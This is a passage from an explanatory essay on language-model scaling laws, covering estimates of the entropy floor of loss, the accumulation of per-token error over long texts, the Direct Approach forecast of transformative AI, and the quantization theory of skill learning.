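The team derived a separate floor for recent web pages, and described the method in much more detail. They took 96 long English passages from an August 2026 crawl of the web, a date chosen to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training, and gave each model up to 1,024 tokens. The fit used 28 groups of models from five families, none with more than about 15 billion parameters. It treated the loss of each group as the sum of three parts:

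loss = E + A / N^α + c / N^γ

E, the floor, is the same for all five families because it depends only on the test passages. The middle term is the error that the models share, and the last term is the error that an ensemble removes, which the team had already measured directly and fitted. The best fit had a floor of 0.458 bits per byte (0.317 nats).

To test how tightly the data constrained that value, the researchers tried a series of other values for the floor, refitted the shared error each time, and kept those whose squared error was at most about 26% above the minimum. This gave a range of 0.375 to 0.508. No model's expected loss can be below the entropy, so they cut the range off at 0.481, the lowest loss any model had achieved on the passages, which came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

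The following table gives their losses in bits per byte and the reducible share of each loss at the bottom of the range, at the best match and at the top.

| Model | Loss | Reducible if floor is 0.375 | If 0.458 | If 0.481 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.481 | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.491 | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.509 | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.527 | 29% | 13% | 9% |
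| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 34% | 20% | 16% |

The right-hand column is the most reliable because it only compares each model with the best one, without extrapolating. A later model's loss on these passages was 16% lower than Qwen2.5-72B's, so at least 16% of Qwen2.5-72B's loss was reducible. With only 96 passages, luck could move the figures a little. The floor can be no higher than the best model's loss, so a better model would lower that limit and raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's figure above zero.

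The other two columns depend on extrapolating from models of at most 15 billion parameters to much larger ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The fitted constant may also be higher than the entropy of the passages, which date from August 2026. The five model families were trained on older text, and even an infinitely large model trained on that text might not predict the passages as well as possible.

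The floor also depends on the test text. When the team repeated the exercise on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, the best match was a floor of 0.556 bits per byte, about a fifth higher. Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss of 0.481 on the recent pages with the C4 floor would suggest that the model had beaten the entropy of text, which is impossible. The order of the models also changes, with Kimi having the lower loss in the character study and DeepSeek on the recent pages.

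Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results. It affects their forecast of how large models must be before two of them together predict better than one model with twice the parameters, trained on the same data. For Pythia, a family of open research models, the forecast is about 3 trillion parameters per model with the floor at one end of the range and about 1,600 trillion with it at the other.

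The remaining error does not seem to be mostly misplaced confidence, which would be easy to fix. Adjusting the predictions of 45 public models, without giving the adjustment any access to the text, reduced the loss by less than 0.34% in every case. A more flexible adjustment might reduce it further, but the result suggests that most of the reducible loss comes from information in the context that the models fail to use.

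If the central estimate of the entropy floor is right, premise 2 is reasonable for the best open models, which could lower their loss on recent web pages by at most another 5% to 7%. If the floor is at the low end of the estimated range, which the evidence does not rule out, they could lower it by more than a fifth.

### Closed models

All the models in these comparisons have public weights, so anyone with enough hardware can calculate their loss on a chosen text. Outsiders can learn a closed model's loss only if the developer publishes it or gives access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token of a supplied text. The estimates above therefore do not cover the closed models of 2025 and 2026.

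A published pretraining loss would only partly fill the gap, because it would be measured on the developer's own mixture of text with its own tokenizer, and the entropy of that mixture would still be unknown. To test premise 2, a developer would also have to release the test text or report results on a public text whose entropy floor others had estimated.

### What a flattening loss curve implies

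When loss follows a power law, a flat loss curve does not show that a model is near the floor, though people often infer this. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, ten times the compute leaves 68% of it, and each halving takes 64 times the compute. These ratios are the same whether the reducible loss is a whole nat or a hundredth of one.

On a plot with ordinary axes, the curve therefore shows a steep drop followed by a nearly flat stretch at any distance from the floor, as long as the axes are rescaled to the starting point. If a developer increases compute from 1 unit to 10, the reducible loss falls by 32% of its starting value. Going from 10 units to 19 removes only another 7%. The second stretch looks nearly flat beside the first, although more than 60% of the starting reducible loss remains.

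The exponent of −1/6 is approximate. When a fixed compute budget is split optimally between model size N and data D, N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β) and D as compute to the power α/(α+β). Both shrinking terms in the loss therefore fall as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). The original Chinchilla constants give an exponent of −0.155, and the refitted ones give −0.178. Two of the fits by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fall even more slowly, but those models did not split their compute optimally.

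| Fit | Power of compute | Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, refitted | −0.178 | 66% | 49 times |
| Round figure | −1/6 | 68% | 64 times |
| Chinchilla, original | −0.155 | 70% | 88 times |
| DataDecide, small open models | −0.128 | 74% | 220 times |
| Byte-level models | −0.093 | 81% | about 1,800 times |

The first and third rows also show why another training run would do little to determine the floor. For a model at 2.0 nats per token, the refitted law predicts a loss of 1.94 after ten times the compute, and the original law predicts 1.91. These predictions differ by only 0.03, although the two laws' floors differ by 0.12.

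These ratios support the claim that each further reduction in loss takes a lot of resources. That claim is weaker than premise 2, because it would be true whether models were near the floor or far from it.

### Gains that cancel losses

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, offer a different explanation for slow progress. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. In every run the loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after about 5,000 training steps. The published loss curves of two larger models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, show the same slowdown.

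One training step changes the parameters for all tokens at once, so it can improve the prediction of some tokens and worsen that of others. The researchers measured this cancellation as

cancellation = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the sizes of the changes

If the losses on four tokens change by −0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.1, the changes sum to −0.2 and their absolute values sum to 1.0. The cancellation is 0.8, so the net decrease is only a fifth of the total movement.

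During the slowdown, cancellation rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of movement that counted as progress fell from 50% to 5%, which made learning ten times slower. The average size of the change per token also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, but this accounts for a factor of only 1.5. The models were still changing their predictions, but they lost on some tokens most of what they gained on others.

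The floor cannot explain the bend in the smaller models. The 14-million-parameter model's improvement slowed at a loss of 4.05 nats per token, but the 472-million-parameter model reached 2.80 in the same experiments, so the smaller model still had at least 1.25 nats of reducible loss when it slowed. Larger models slowed at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards. Mircea and colleagues found that the larger models had more parameters where changes that lowered the loss on some tokens did not raise it on others. They suggest that developers might reduce this conflict between tokens directly, without larger models, but they have not shown a way to do it.

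However, cancellation alone does not show that a model is far from the floor, because the pushes from different documents would also cancel exactly in a perfect model, which predicts the true probabilities. To tell the two cases apart, we can check whether a larger or better-trained model reaches a lower loss on the same text. By this test, the 14-million-parameter model was far from the floor. The test can't yet be applied to the model with the lowest loss in the world, because there is no better model to compare it with.

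## What a small error per token adds up to over a long text

Loss is an average per token, but people use language models to write whole answers, programs and reports. An error that looks negligible on one token adds up over thousands of them. This is a first reply to premise 3, the claim that a model with little loss left to remove has little capability left to gain.

### Adding up the error

Take a text of n tokens. Let P be the probability that a human writer produces it, and Q the probability that the model does. Each is a product with one factor per token, where p₁ and q₁ are the true and model probabilities of the first token, p₂ and q₂ those of the second token given the first, and so on. Dividing P by Q and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

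ln (P/Q) = ln (p₁/q₁) + ln (p₂/q₂) + … + ln (pₙ/qₙ)

Now average both sides over the texts that people write. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts. Each term on the right becomes the KL divergence at one position, which is the reducible loss there. So

KL divergence over the text = n × average reducible loss per token

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It holds even when the tokens are dependent, because each factor is conditioned on all the tokens before it.

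The ratio P/Q also measures evidence. Suppose an ideal reader knows both sets of probabilities and initially thinks a person and the model are equally likely to have written the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the person after reading it are P/Q. On human text, the logarithm of those odds rises with each token by the reducible loss, on average. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so the reader needs about 30 tokens to reach them if the reducible loss is 0.1 nats per token and about 300 if it is 0.01.

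How quickly a reader can recognise the model's own text depends on the average of ln (Q/P) over texts that the model writes. This is the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), which the training loss does not measure. The two divergences are nearly equal when the model is close to the truth. For the model in the first section that gave probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they are 0.0294 and 0.0290 bits. With that approximation, the reader also reaches 20-to-1 odds that a text is the model's at the same lengths of 30 and 300 tokens.

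These lengths are averages. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) compares the running total of evidence to a random walk with drift. If each token carries only a little evidence, the variance of the total is about twice its mean. At 300 tokens and 0.01 nats per token, the total averages 3 nats with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the evidence favors the wrong author in roughly one text in nine.

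### What short texts guarantee

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the model can differ from human writers on a text of a given length:

largest difference in the probability of any event ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

If the total divergence between two authors' texts is 0.5 nats, any yes-or-no property of a text can be at most 50 percentage points more common in one author's texts than in the other's. Such properties include containing a correct answer and persuading a judge that a person wrote the text. A judge guessing which of two equally likely authors wrote a text is therefore right at most 75% of the time.

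| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Length at which no judge can exceed 61% accuracy | Length at which no judge can exceed 75% | Average length for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 token | 5 tokens | 30 tokens |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 500 | 3,000 |

Once the total reaches 2 nats, the inequality allows a difference of 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Below 2 nats, it limits differences in ability as well as style. Suppose people answer a certain kind of question in 50 tokens and are right 90% of the time. A model with a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token on those answers is then right at least 40% of the time. This holds even when the model reads its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, because P and Q are probabilities of whole texts.

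Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss only 5% above the entropy of recent web pages. That gap, about 0.016 nats per byte, would give an ideal reader 20-to-1 odds that a human rather than the model wrote a passage after about 190 characters, or 30 words. If the entropy is at the bottom of their range, seven words would be enough. A model can therefore be within a few percent of the floor and still be far from reproducing a page of human writing.

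### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this calculation to forecast AI progress, a method they call the Direct Approach. They wanted an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace a human expert on a long task.

Their central quantity, k-performance, is the average amount of output that a judge needs to tell the model from a human expert. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program should play about as well as a grandmaster. The method has five premises:

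1. A model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert.
2. The Chinchilla scaling law continues to hold at far larger amounts of compute, and its constant E is the entropy of the text.
3. Human judges gather evidence more slowly than an ideal reader, by a constant "slowdown factor".
4. Language is regular enough that a long sample represents the whole.
5. For a given task, there is some length at which indistinguishable output is good enough.

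Together they give a simple formula:

length before detection ≈ slowdown factor × ln (odds required) / reducible loss

Liu assumes a slowdown factor of 10 and required odds of 10 to 1. Under these assumptions, a model needs a reducible loss of at most 0.023 nats to go undetected for 1,000 tokens. Using a public estimate of GPT-4's training compute and the original Chinchilla constants, Liu calculates that GPT-4 would go undetected for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. Going undetected for a 4,000-word scientific paper, which is 27 times longer, would take about two billion times as much compute and cost roughly 200 years of world economic output. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT.

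Barnett and Besiroglu treat such figures as upper bounds because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A program can play Go extremely well in a style no human player would use.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the compute estimate with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It based the required length on that of a scientific paper, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. One version gave a 57% probability by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI revised the inputs several times, and other published outputs have medians of 2033 and 2036. Epoch AI warned that these forecasts were not its authors' overall views. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett wrote that the framework would most likely turn out to be useless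 for forecasting transformative AI.

The dates depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that requiring ten times the length moved the median from 2033 to 2057, and that assuming judges only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the model with participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75% when asked directly.

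Epoch estimated the slowdown factor by polling its staff, whose median answer was 53. Liu used an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with the evidence that an ideal judge should get from GPT-4 and estimated a factor of 5 to 14. Unlike the poll, this estimate is based on behaviour, but the game used several models, and GPT-4's loss is unpublished.

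### Objections to the calculation

The Direct Approach treats the fitted floor as the entropy of text, but the two may differ. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls this constant a "dangling parameter". The choice of constants strongly affects the forecast. When Convergence Analysis replaced the original constants with the refitted ones in a separate Epoch notebook, the median compute requirement fell from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations. A floor above the entropy would also limit how much text a model could write before an ideal reader could tell it from human text. If the fitted floor included 0.05 nats of error per token that no amount of scale could remove, after about 60 tokens that reader would have 20-to-1 odds that a model wrote the text.

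The law also describes internet text, while the forecast is about scientific papers. A commenter on Barnett's post asked whether future training data that has little to do with science could keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability. Barnett had acknowledged in the post that the method needs scaling data from better text.

Very different mistakes can also produce the same average loss. Imagine two models that are perfect except for one flaw, which for simplicity affects every token. Where people choose evenly between two synonyms, model A picks one of them 57% of the time. Model B gives a 1% probability to a disastrous token that no person would write, such as the wrong sign in an equation. Both have a reducible loss of about 0.01 nats per token.

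Model A's texts are all sound, but only about 5% of model B's 300-token texts are free of disasters. Model B is also easier to detect than the formula implies, because its first disastrous token appears after 100 tokens on average and a reader who sees it needs no more evidence. The 2023 review raised this problem of rare but obvious signs, with the example of badly drawn hands in computer-generated images. *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues, 2026) found that the signal separating human from machine text is uneven across tokens, so averaging it can mislead a detector.

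Model A also shows that detectable text can be fully competent. The Direct Approach allows for this by claiming only an upper bound. Its first premise is that undetectable text is competent, which Barnett defends by arguing that a judge could use any defect in competence to tell the texts apart. This argument is convincing for an ideal judge but much weaker for a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53, who uses only about 2% of the available evidence. Such a judge might notice odd phrasing and miss an invalid step in a proof. In the formula, a worse judge makes the same model appear capable of longer work.

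A model that writes papers indistinguishable from human ones may still be unable to do research. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* treats forming hypotheses, running experiments and collecting data as part of the task of writing a good paper. Barnett argues that this may be reasonable if readers judge the papers to be high-quality and honest.

### Errors that a model can correct

In a familiar argument about long outputs, each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, so a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time, and that chance falls exponentially with length. Majumdar proves a version of this, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. If every token has at least a probability ε of making the output unacceptable, the probability that n tokens are acceptable is at most e^(−εn). He also shows that a checker that finds and repairs mistakes slows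 the decline, and argues that this works better for code, where errors tend to show up near where they occur, than for poetry.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption of a uniform error rate, noting that models write coherent texts of many pages and often correct themselves along the way. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, that errors spread because a standard model cannot revise a token after choosing it, so they trained models to go back and replace recent tokens. Both points can be true, since a model solving a problem can write that its previous step was wrong and still reach the right answer, but a wrong line in a finished program stays wrong unless someone edits it.

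*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested self-correction by planting errors in the reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every model recovered some of the time, but success rates dropped by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones, excluding the reasoning model R1. Self-correction therefore weakens the exponential argument but does not eliminate it, and larger models seem to benefit more.

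### How much halving the loss can matter

Halving the reducible loss, however small it already is, doubles both the length at which an ideal reader reaches any given odds and the length covered by Pinsker's guarantee. Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. To keep the total divergence over a paper of that length below 3 nats, a model would need a reducible loss of about 0.0005 nats per token. If its total loss were 2 nats per token, 99.97% of it would be entropy.

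The effect on task success depends on how many errors are fatal. The table uses a simple model in which fatal errors are independent and occur at a constant rate per token.

| Length of task | Success with 1 fatal error per 1,000 tokens | Success with the rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 8% |

Success becomes only slightly more likely on the short task but about twelve times more likely on the longest. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a similar calculation for multi-step tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.5% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 138. The paper's experiments found that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks, so these figures are only a guide.

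The accumulation argument is weakest in assuming that lower loss means fewer fatal errors. Halving model B's reducible loss would halve its rate of fatal errors, but halving model A's would only make its choice of synonyms more natural. A model that learned to catch half of its fatal errors would get the same gain in the table with no change in its pretraining loss. Each halving of the loss also takes a very large amount of compute. The argument therefore shows that a small gap per token does not have to mean there is little left to gain, but it does not establish that closing the gap would make a model more capable, or that any developer could afford to close it.

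## Rare, hard tokens and how little they weigh in the average loss

A second reply to premise 3 is that a model's errors are spread unevenly over a text, whereas the accumulation argument treats them as even. Many tokens are nearly certain, some are unpredictable for anyone, and a few depend on knowing a fact or getting a calculation right. If the abilities people want show up mostly on those few tokens, a model can improve a great deal while its average loss barely changes.

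### One token in a thousand

Suppose a 1,000-token answer to a medical question depends on one token that names the right drug. An older model gives that token a probability of 0.1 and a newer model gives it 0.9, so the newer model names the right drug nine times in ten instead of once. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but if the models agree on every other token, the average loss over the answer falls by only 0.0022 nats. If the average was 2 nats, that is a drop of about 0.1%, and the perplexity goes from 7.39 to 7.37.

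A model would get the same reduction by making every token in the answer 0.2% more probable, which no reader would notice. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with a loss of 2.0 would also get this reduction from about 7% more training compute. The average loss alone cannot show which of these happened.

The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies. Its last column assumes a reducible loss of 0.064 nats per token, which is the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss and the central estimate of the entropy floor by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, if tokens average four bytes.

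| One deciding token in every | Fall in average loss (nats) | Share of a loss of 2 nats | Share of a reducible loss of 0.064 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.022 | 1.1% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.11% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.00022 | 0.011% | 0.34% |

The same arithmetic limits how many tokens a low-loss model can predict much worse than the context allows. If the context fully determines a token and the model gives it a probability of only 0.1, that token adds 2.3 nats of reducible loss. With an average reducible loss of 0.064 nats, at most 28 tokens in every 1,000 can be like that, and only if the model makes no other errors. If the floor is at the bottom of the estimated range, the limit is about 128 in 1,000. The limit shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, so a model that reached the floor would have no such tokens left, except in contexts too rare to affect the average.

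### What the average is made of

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens of mixed text for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on a larger share of tokens. But these tokens added very little to the mean loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the models had given probabilities between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. One token with a loss of 8 bits adds as much to the total as 800 tokens with a loss of 0.01 bits.

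Most tokens are easy to predict, but the badly predicted ones contribute most of the average loss. Some of their loss is entropy, and some comes from missing knowledge. A model might give a probability of 1 in 256 to the name after "I went to the lake with my cousin", and the same to "tungsten" after "The element with atomic number 74 is". Each adds 8 bits to the total loss, but nearly all of the loss on the name is entropy, while nearly all of the loss on "tungsten" comes from missing knowledge.

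A fitted floor can also mix entropy with model error. Henighan and colleagues trained models on computer-generated mathematics problems and counted the loss only on the answers. Each problem has one right answer, so the answers' entropy should be close to zero. On test problems harder than those in training, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per token when they scaled model size and 0.14 when they scaled compute. Larger models of the same kind might never have solved all of these problems, because the training data did not cover them. Even so, treating the constant as entropy would count wrong answers as randomness.

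### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues also proposed a theory of how a smooth loss curve could arise from many separate abilities. They call the basic units "quanta", by analogy with Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum is an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. The theory has three assumptions:

1. Predicting text breaks down into separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks.
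2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model therefore has the skills of a smaller one plus some more.
3. The frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose that each token needs one skill, and that its loss is b nats for a model without the skill and a nats for a model with it. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has

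loss = a + (b − a) × share of tokens that need a rarer skill

Summing the power law over the skills beyond the n-th shows that this share is proportional to 1/n^α, so the reducible loss (the loss above a) also falls as 1/n^α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as 1/N^α, which is the size term of a scaling law. For the data term, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs the same number of examples to learn each skill. About D^(1/(α+1)) skills then appear often enough in D tokens of text to be learned, and the reducible loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)). With Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, a little below the fitted 0.28.

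In this theory, the number of skills keeps growing in proportion to model size, even when the loss curve looks flat. With an exponent of 0.34, each halving of the reducible loss requires about 7.7 times as many skills. Suppose a model with a reducible loss of 0.2 nats has 10,000 skills. At 0.1 nats it would have about 77,000, and at 0.05 nats about 590,000. The second halving removes half as much loss as the first but adds almost eight times as many skills.

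Whether this refutes premise 3 depends on how often people need each skill. If users needed each skill as often as it comes up in ordinary text, the share of requests that a model could not handle would shrink in step with its reducible loss, so a small remaining loss would mean few failures. But someone who asks a model to debug a program or check a proof needs skills that are very rare in ordinary text, and a tiny reduction in average loss could give the model the skill that person needs.

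Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task. Each input held 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

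The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills, but gradual improvement would also occur if models did not learn in separate units at all. They call the assumption of separate units probably their riskiest.

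In another test, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that pushed its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups looked like a coherent skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group size should fall with rank to the power −1.08, and the measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The prediction was based on how the total loss fell with model size, although the theory concerns only the loss above the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues subtracted an estimated floor and got a steeper exponent for Pythia, 0.19, which would change the prediction to −1.19, but the measurement is too rough to favour either figure.

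*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. It offers a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, but does not claim that this model fully describes real scaling either. Both models treat skills as separate, so the objection about gradual learning applies to both.

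### Combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* offers an explanation for why training on ten times as much text can change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its loss. It argues that most of the loss is entropy, which scaling cannot reduce, and that mistakes in understanding belong to the reducible part. In its version of the Chinchilla law, the reducible part falls by about half when model size and training text both grow tenfold.

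It illustrates this with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt that "they" means the councilmen, so the answer to "Who feared violence?" has zero entropy. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that answer, all of it reducible.

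The theory divides text into pieces ranging from a paragraph to a few pages. Understanding each piece takes k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood the piece. The main assumption is that a model's average loss on these questions tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text to within perhaps 10%.

A low average error rate does not by itself guarantee competence at most skills. The model could fail on every piece that requires one particular skill, such as understanding irony. But each piece needs several skills at random, so the failures cannot all fall on a large group of skills while sparing the rest. Let θ be the share of pieces on which the model makes a mistake. The paper proves that at least a share 1 − u of the skills have a failure rate of at most m times θ, provided that

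H(θ) < k × θ × D(m × u, u)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities m × u and u. The condition in the paper is longer but equivalent. If each piece needs 8 skills and the model fails on 10% of pieces, at least 80% of the skills have a failure rate below about 31%. If the model fails on only 5% of pieces, the bound drops to about 16%. Requiring more skills per piece also lowers the bound. With 16 skills per piece and failures on 10% of pieces, it is about 24% instead of 31%.

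The result on combinations follows from joining pieces. Suppose the model's reducible loss halves, and with it the share of pieces on which it fails. A joined pair of pieces now contains a mistake about as often as a single piece did before. Each joined pair uses 2k random skills, which make k random pairs of skills. So, by the same theorem, the model is guaranteed to handle most pairs of skills at least as well as it was guaranteed to handle single skills before the loss fell. After another halving, the guarantee extends to groups of four.

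With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion groups of four. A training set of ten trillion tokens could not contain most of those groups, so a model that handles them must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. On this theory, each halving of the reducible loss doubles the number of skills a model can use together, no matter how small the loss already is.

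The weak point is the main assumption, which treats remaining loss as misunderstanding and so comes close to assuming that premise 3 is false. A model whose only flaw is an odd preference between synonyms would have reducible loss and still answer every question correctly. The paper supports the assumption by proving that a question linked to the model's error exists at each position in a text. But that question is which of two lists contains the next word, and the paper concedes that such questions are fairly artificial.

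The guarantee also applies only to text like the training text. If a collection contains several kinds of text, such as everyday prose and mathematics, the theory does not determine how quickly the loss falls on each. A model's overall loss could halve because it got better at news and small talk rather than mathematics.

### Progress behind a flat average

Henighan and colleagues' image experiment is the clearest example of ability growing while the average loss levels off. Their models trained on about 100 million web images and generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures one colour value at a time. The fitted floor was 2.20 nats per value. By their formula, going from a million parameters to a billion lowers the loss only from 2.48 to 2.32.

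The researchers turned these models into classifiers by removing the output layer, averaging the model's internal activity over the picture, and training a new layer to name what the picture showed. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. As model size grew, the classification loss kept falling along the same power law, far past the point where the loss for generating images had begun to level off towards its floor.

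An image's class label, like the single deciding token, is a tiny share of what the model has to predict. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while Henighan and colleagues put the entropy of a whole picture of this size at about 6,800 nats. The label is therefore at most about a thousandth of the information a generator has to predict.

The result does not show that the last reductions in generative loss caused the gains in classification. The larger models also had more capacity, which may have helped the new layer learn from the labels. The experiment used small images, and abilities in text may behave differently.

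Another result from Henighan and colleagues fits less well with the idea of sudden gains on rare items. They measured the loss on 1,000 individual test images and found that nearly all of them, from the easiest 1% to the hardest, followed the same kind of smooth curve as the average. A quick check on passages of text showed the same pattern. But each image contains 3,072 predictions, so an abrupt improvement on a handful of them would not be visible in the image's average loss.

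*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the mean had hidden. It also cites work on checkpoints from training, which found that language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues grouped tokens by difficulty, measured by how uncertain one fixed model was about each, so that every group contained the same tokens at every model size. They then measured how much Pythia models that differed only in their random training seed disagreed. Disagreement fell as models grew, but more slowly on harder tokens, which made up a growing share of the total disagreement.

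When models disagree on hard tokens, at least some of them have the probabilities wrong, so some of the loss on those tokens is reducible. If every model knew that a writer was equally likely to choose either of two words, they would all give each word a probability of one half. However, the disagreement accounts for at most about 12% of the Pythia models' reducible loss, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues leave its cause open. Models can disagree about how common a surname is as easily as about a step in a proof.

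Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested models on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes in written notation and formal mathematical proofs. Disagreement was higher on these than on web text, in some cases several times higher. A model can therefore have a small average error on web pages and much larger errors on specialised text.

### Names, typos and the choice of text

Many rare, hard tokens have nothing to do with abilities that people want. They include the names of private individuals, spelling mistakes, dates, and a particular writer's favorite phrases. Some of the loss on these tokens is entropy. A model can reduce the rest by learning, for example, how common each surname or misspelling is, but learning this helps almost nobody.

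Text on a subject that people find hard can still be easy to predict. A good model can have a lower loss on a mathematics textbook than on a personal blog, because the textbook uses standard phrases and each step follows from the one before, while the blog may move from a holiday to a quarrel with a neighbour. The largest losses in web text, and much of what remains to learn from it, may therefore be in intellectually undemanding writing.

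These points support a weaker version of premise 3. If models learn skills in order of frequency, a model trained on ordinary web pages will learn forum slang, celebrity gossip and product descriptions long before it learns research mathematics. At first, better prediction of web text improves almost everything, because a model that cannot write a sentence cannot write a proof either. Later, it does less for mathematics. Scaling on the same text would still help, but very slowly. On this view, most of what models could still learn from web text would not be worth the compute, though plenty remains to be learned.

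The rare-token arithmetic shows only that a small change in loss can hide valuable gains, not that scaling will produce them at a reasonable cost, so it does not answer this objection.

Developers can make a rare skill easier to learn by changing the training text. Michaud and colleagues' theory ranks skills by how often the training text uses them. With a loss-scaling exponent of 0.34, the skill ranked one millionth is about 480 times rarer than the skill ranked ten thousandth. Suppose the rarer skill appears once in every 10 billion tokens and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. On the original mixture, the developer needs 10 trillion tokens and a model large enough for a million skills. If the developer makes the relevant text 480 times as common, about 21 billion tokens are enough, and a model a hundred times smaller can learn the skill.

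Developers cannot get the same effect by repeating the few examples they have. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization theory to explain that model size matters less when unique text is scarce because repeating the same text creates no new rare skills. For the hardest subjects, where people have written little, developers would have to commission new text or generate it.

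Standard pretraining gives every token the same weight. *Rho-1* (2024) instead uses a method called Selective Language Modeling, which concentrates learning on the individual tokens that best suit the model's current stage of training. The method worked in experiments on mathematical and general text, which is direct evidence that a model learns more from some tokens than from others.

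## How well loss predicts performance on tasks

A small fall in loss could accompany a large gain in ability. To see whether this happens in practice, researchers have trained families of models and compared each model's loss with its scores on downstream tasks, such as exam questions and word problems.

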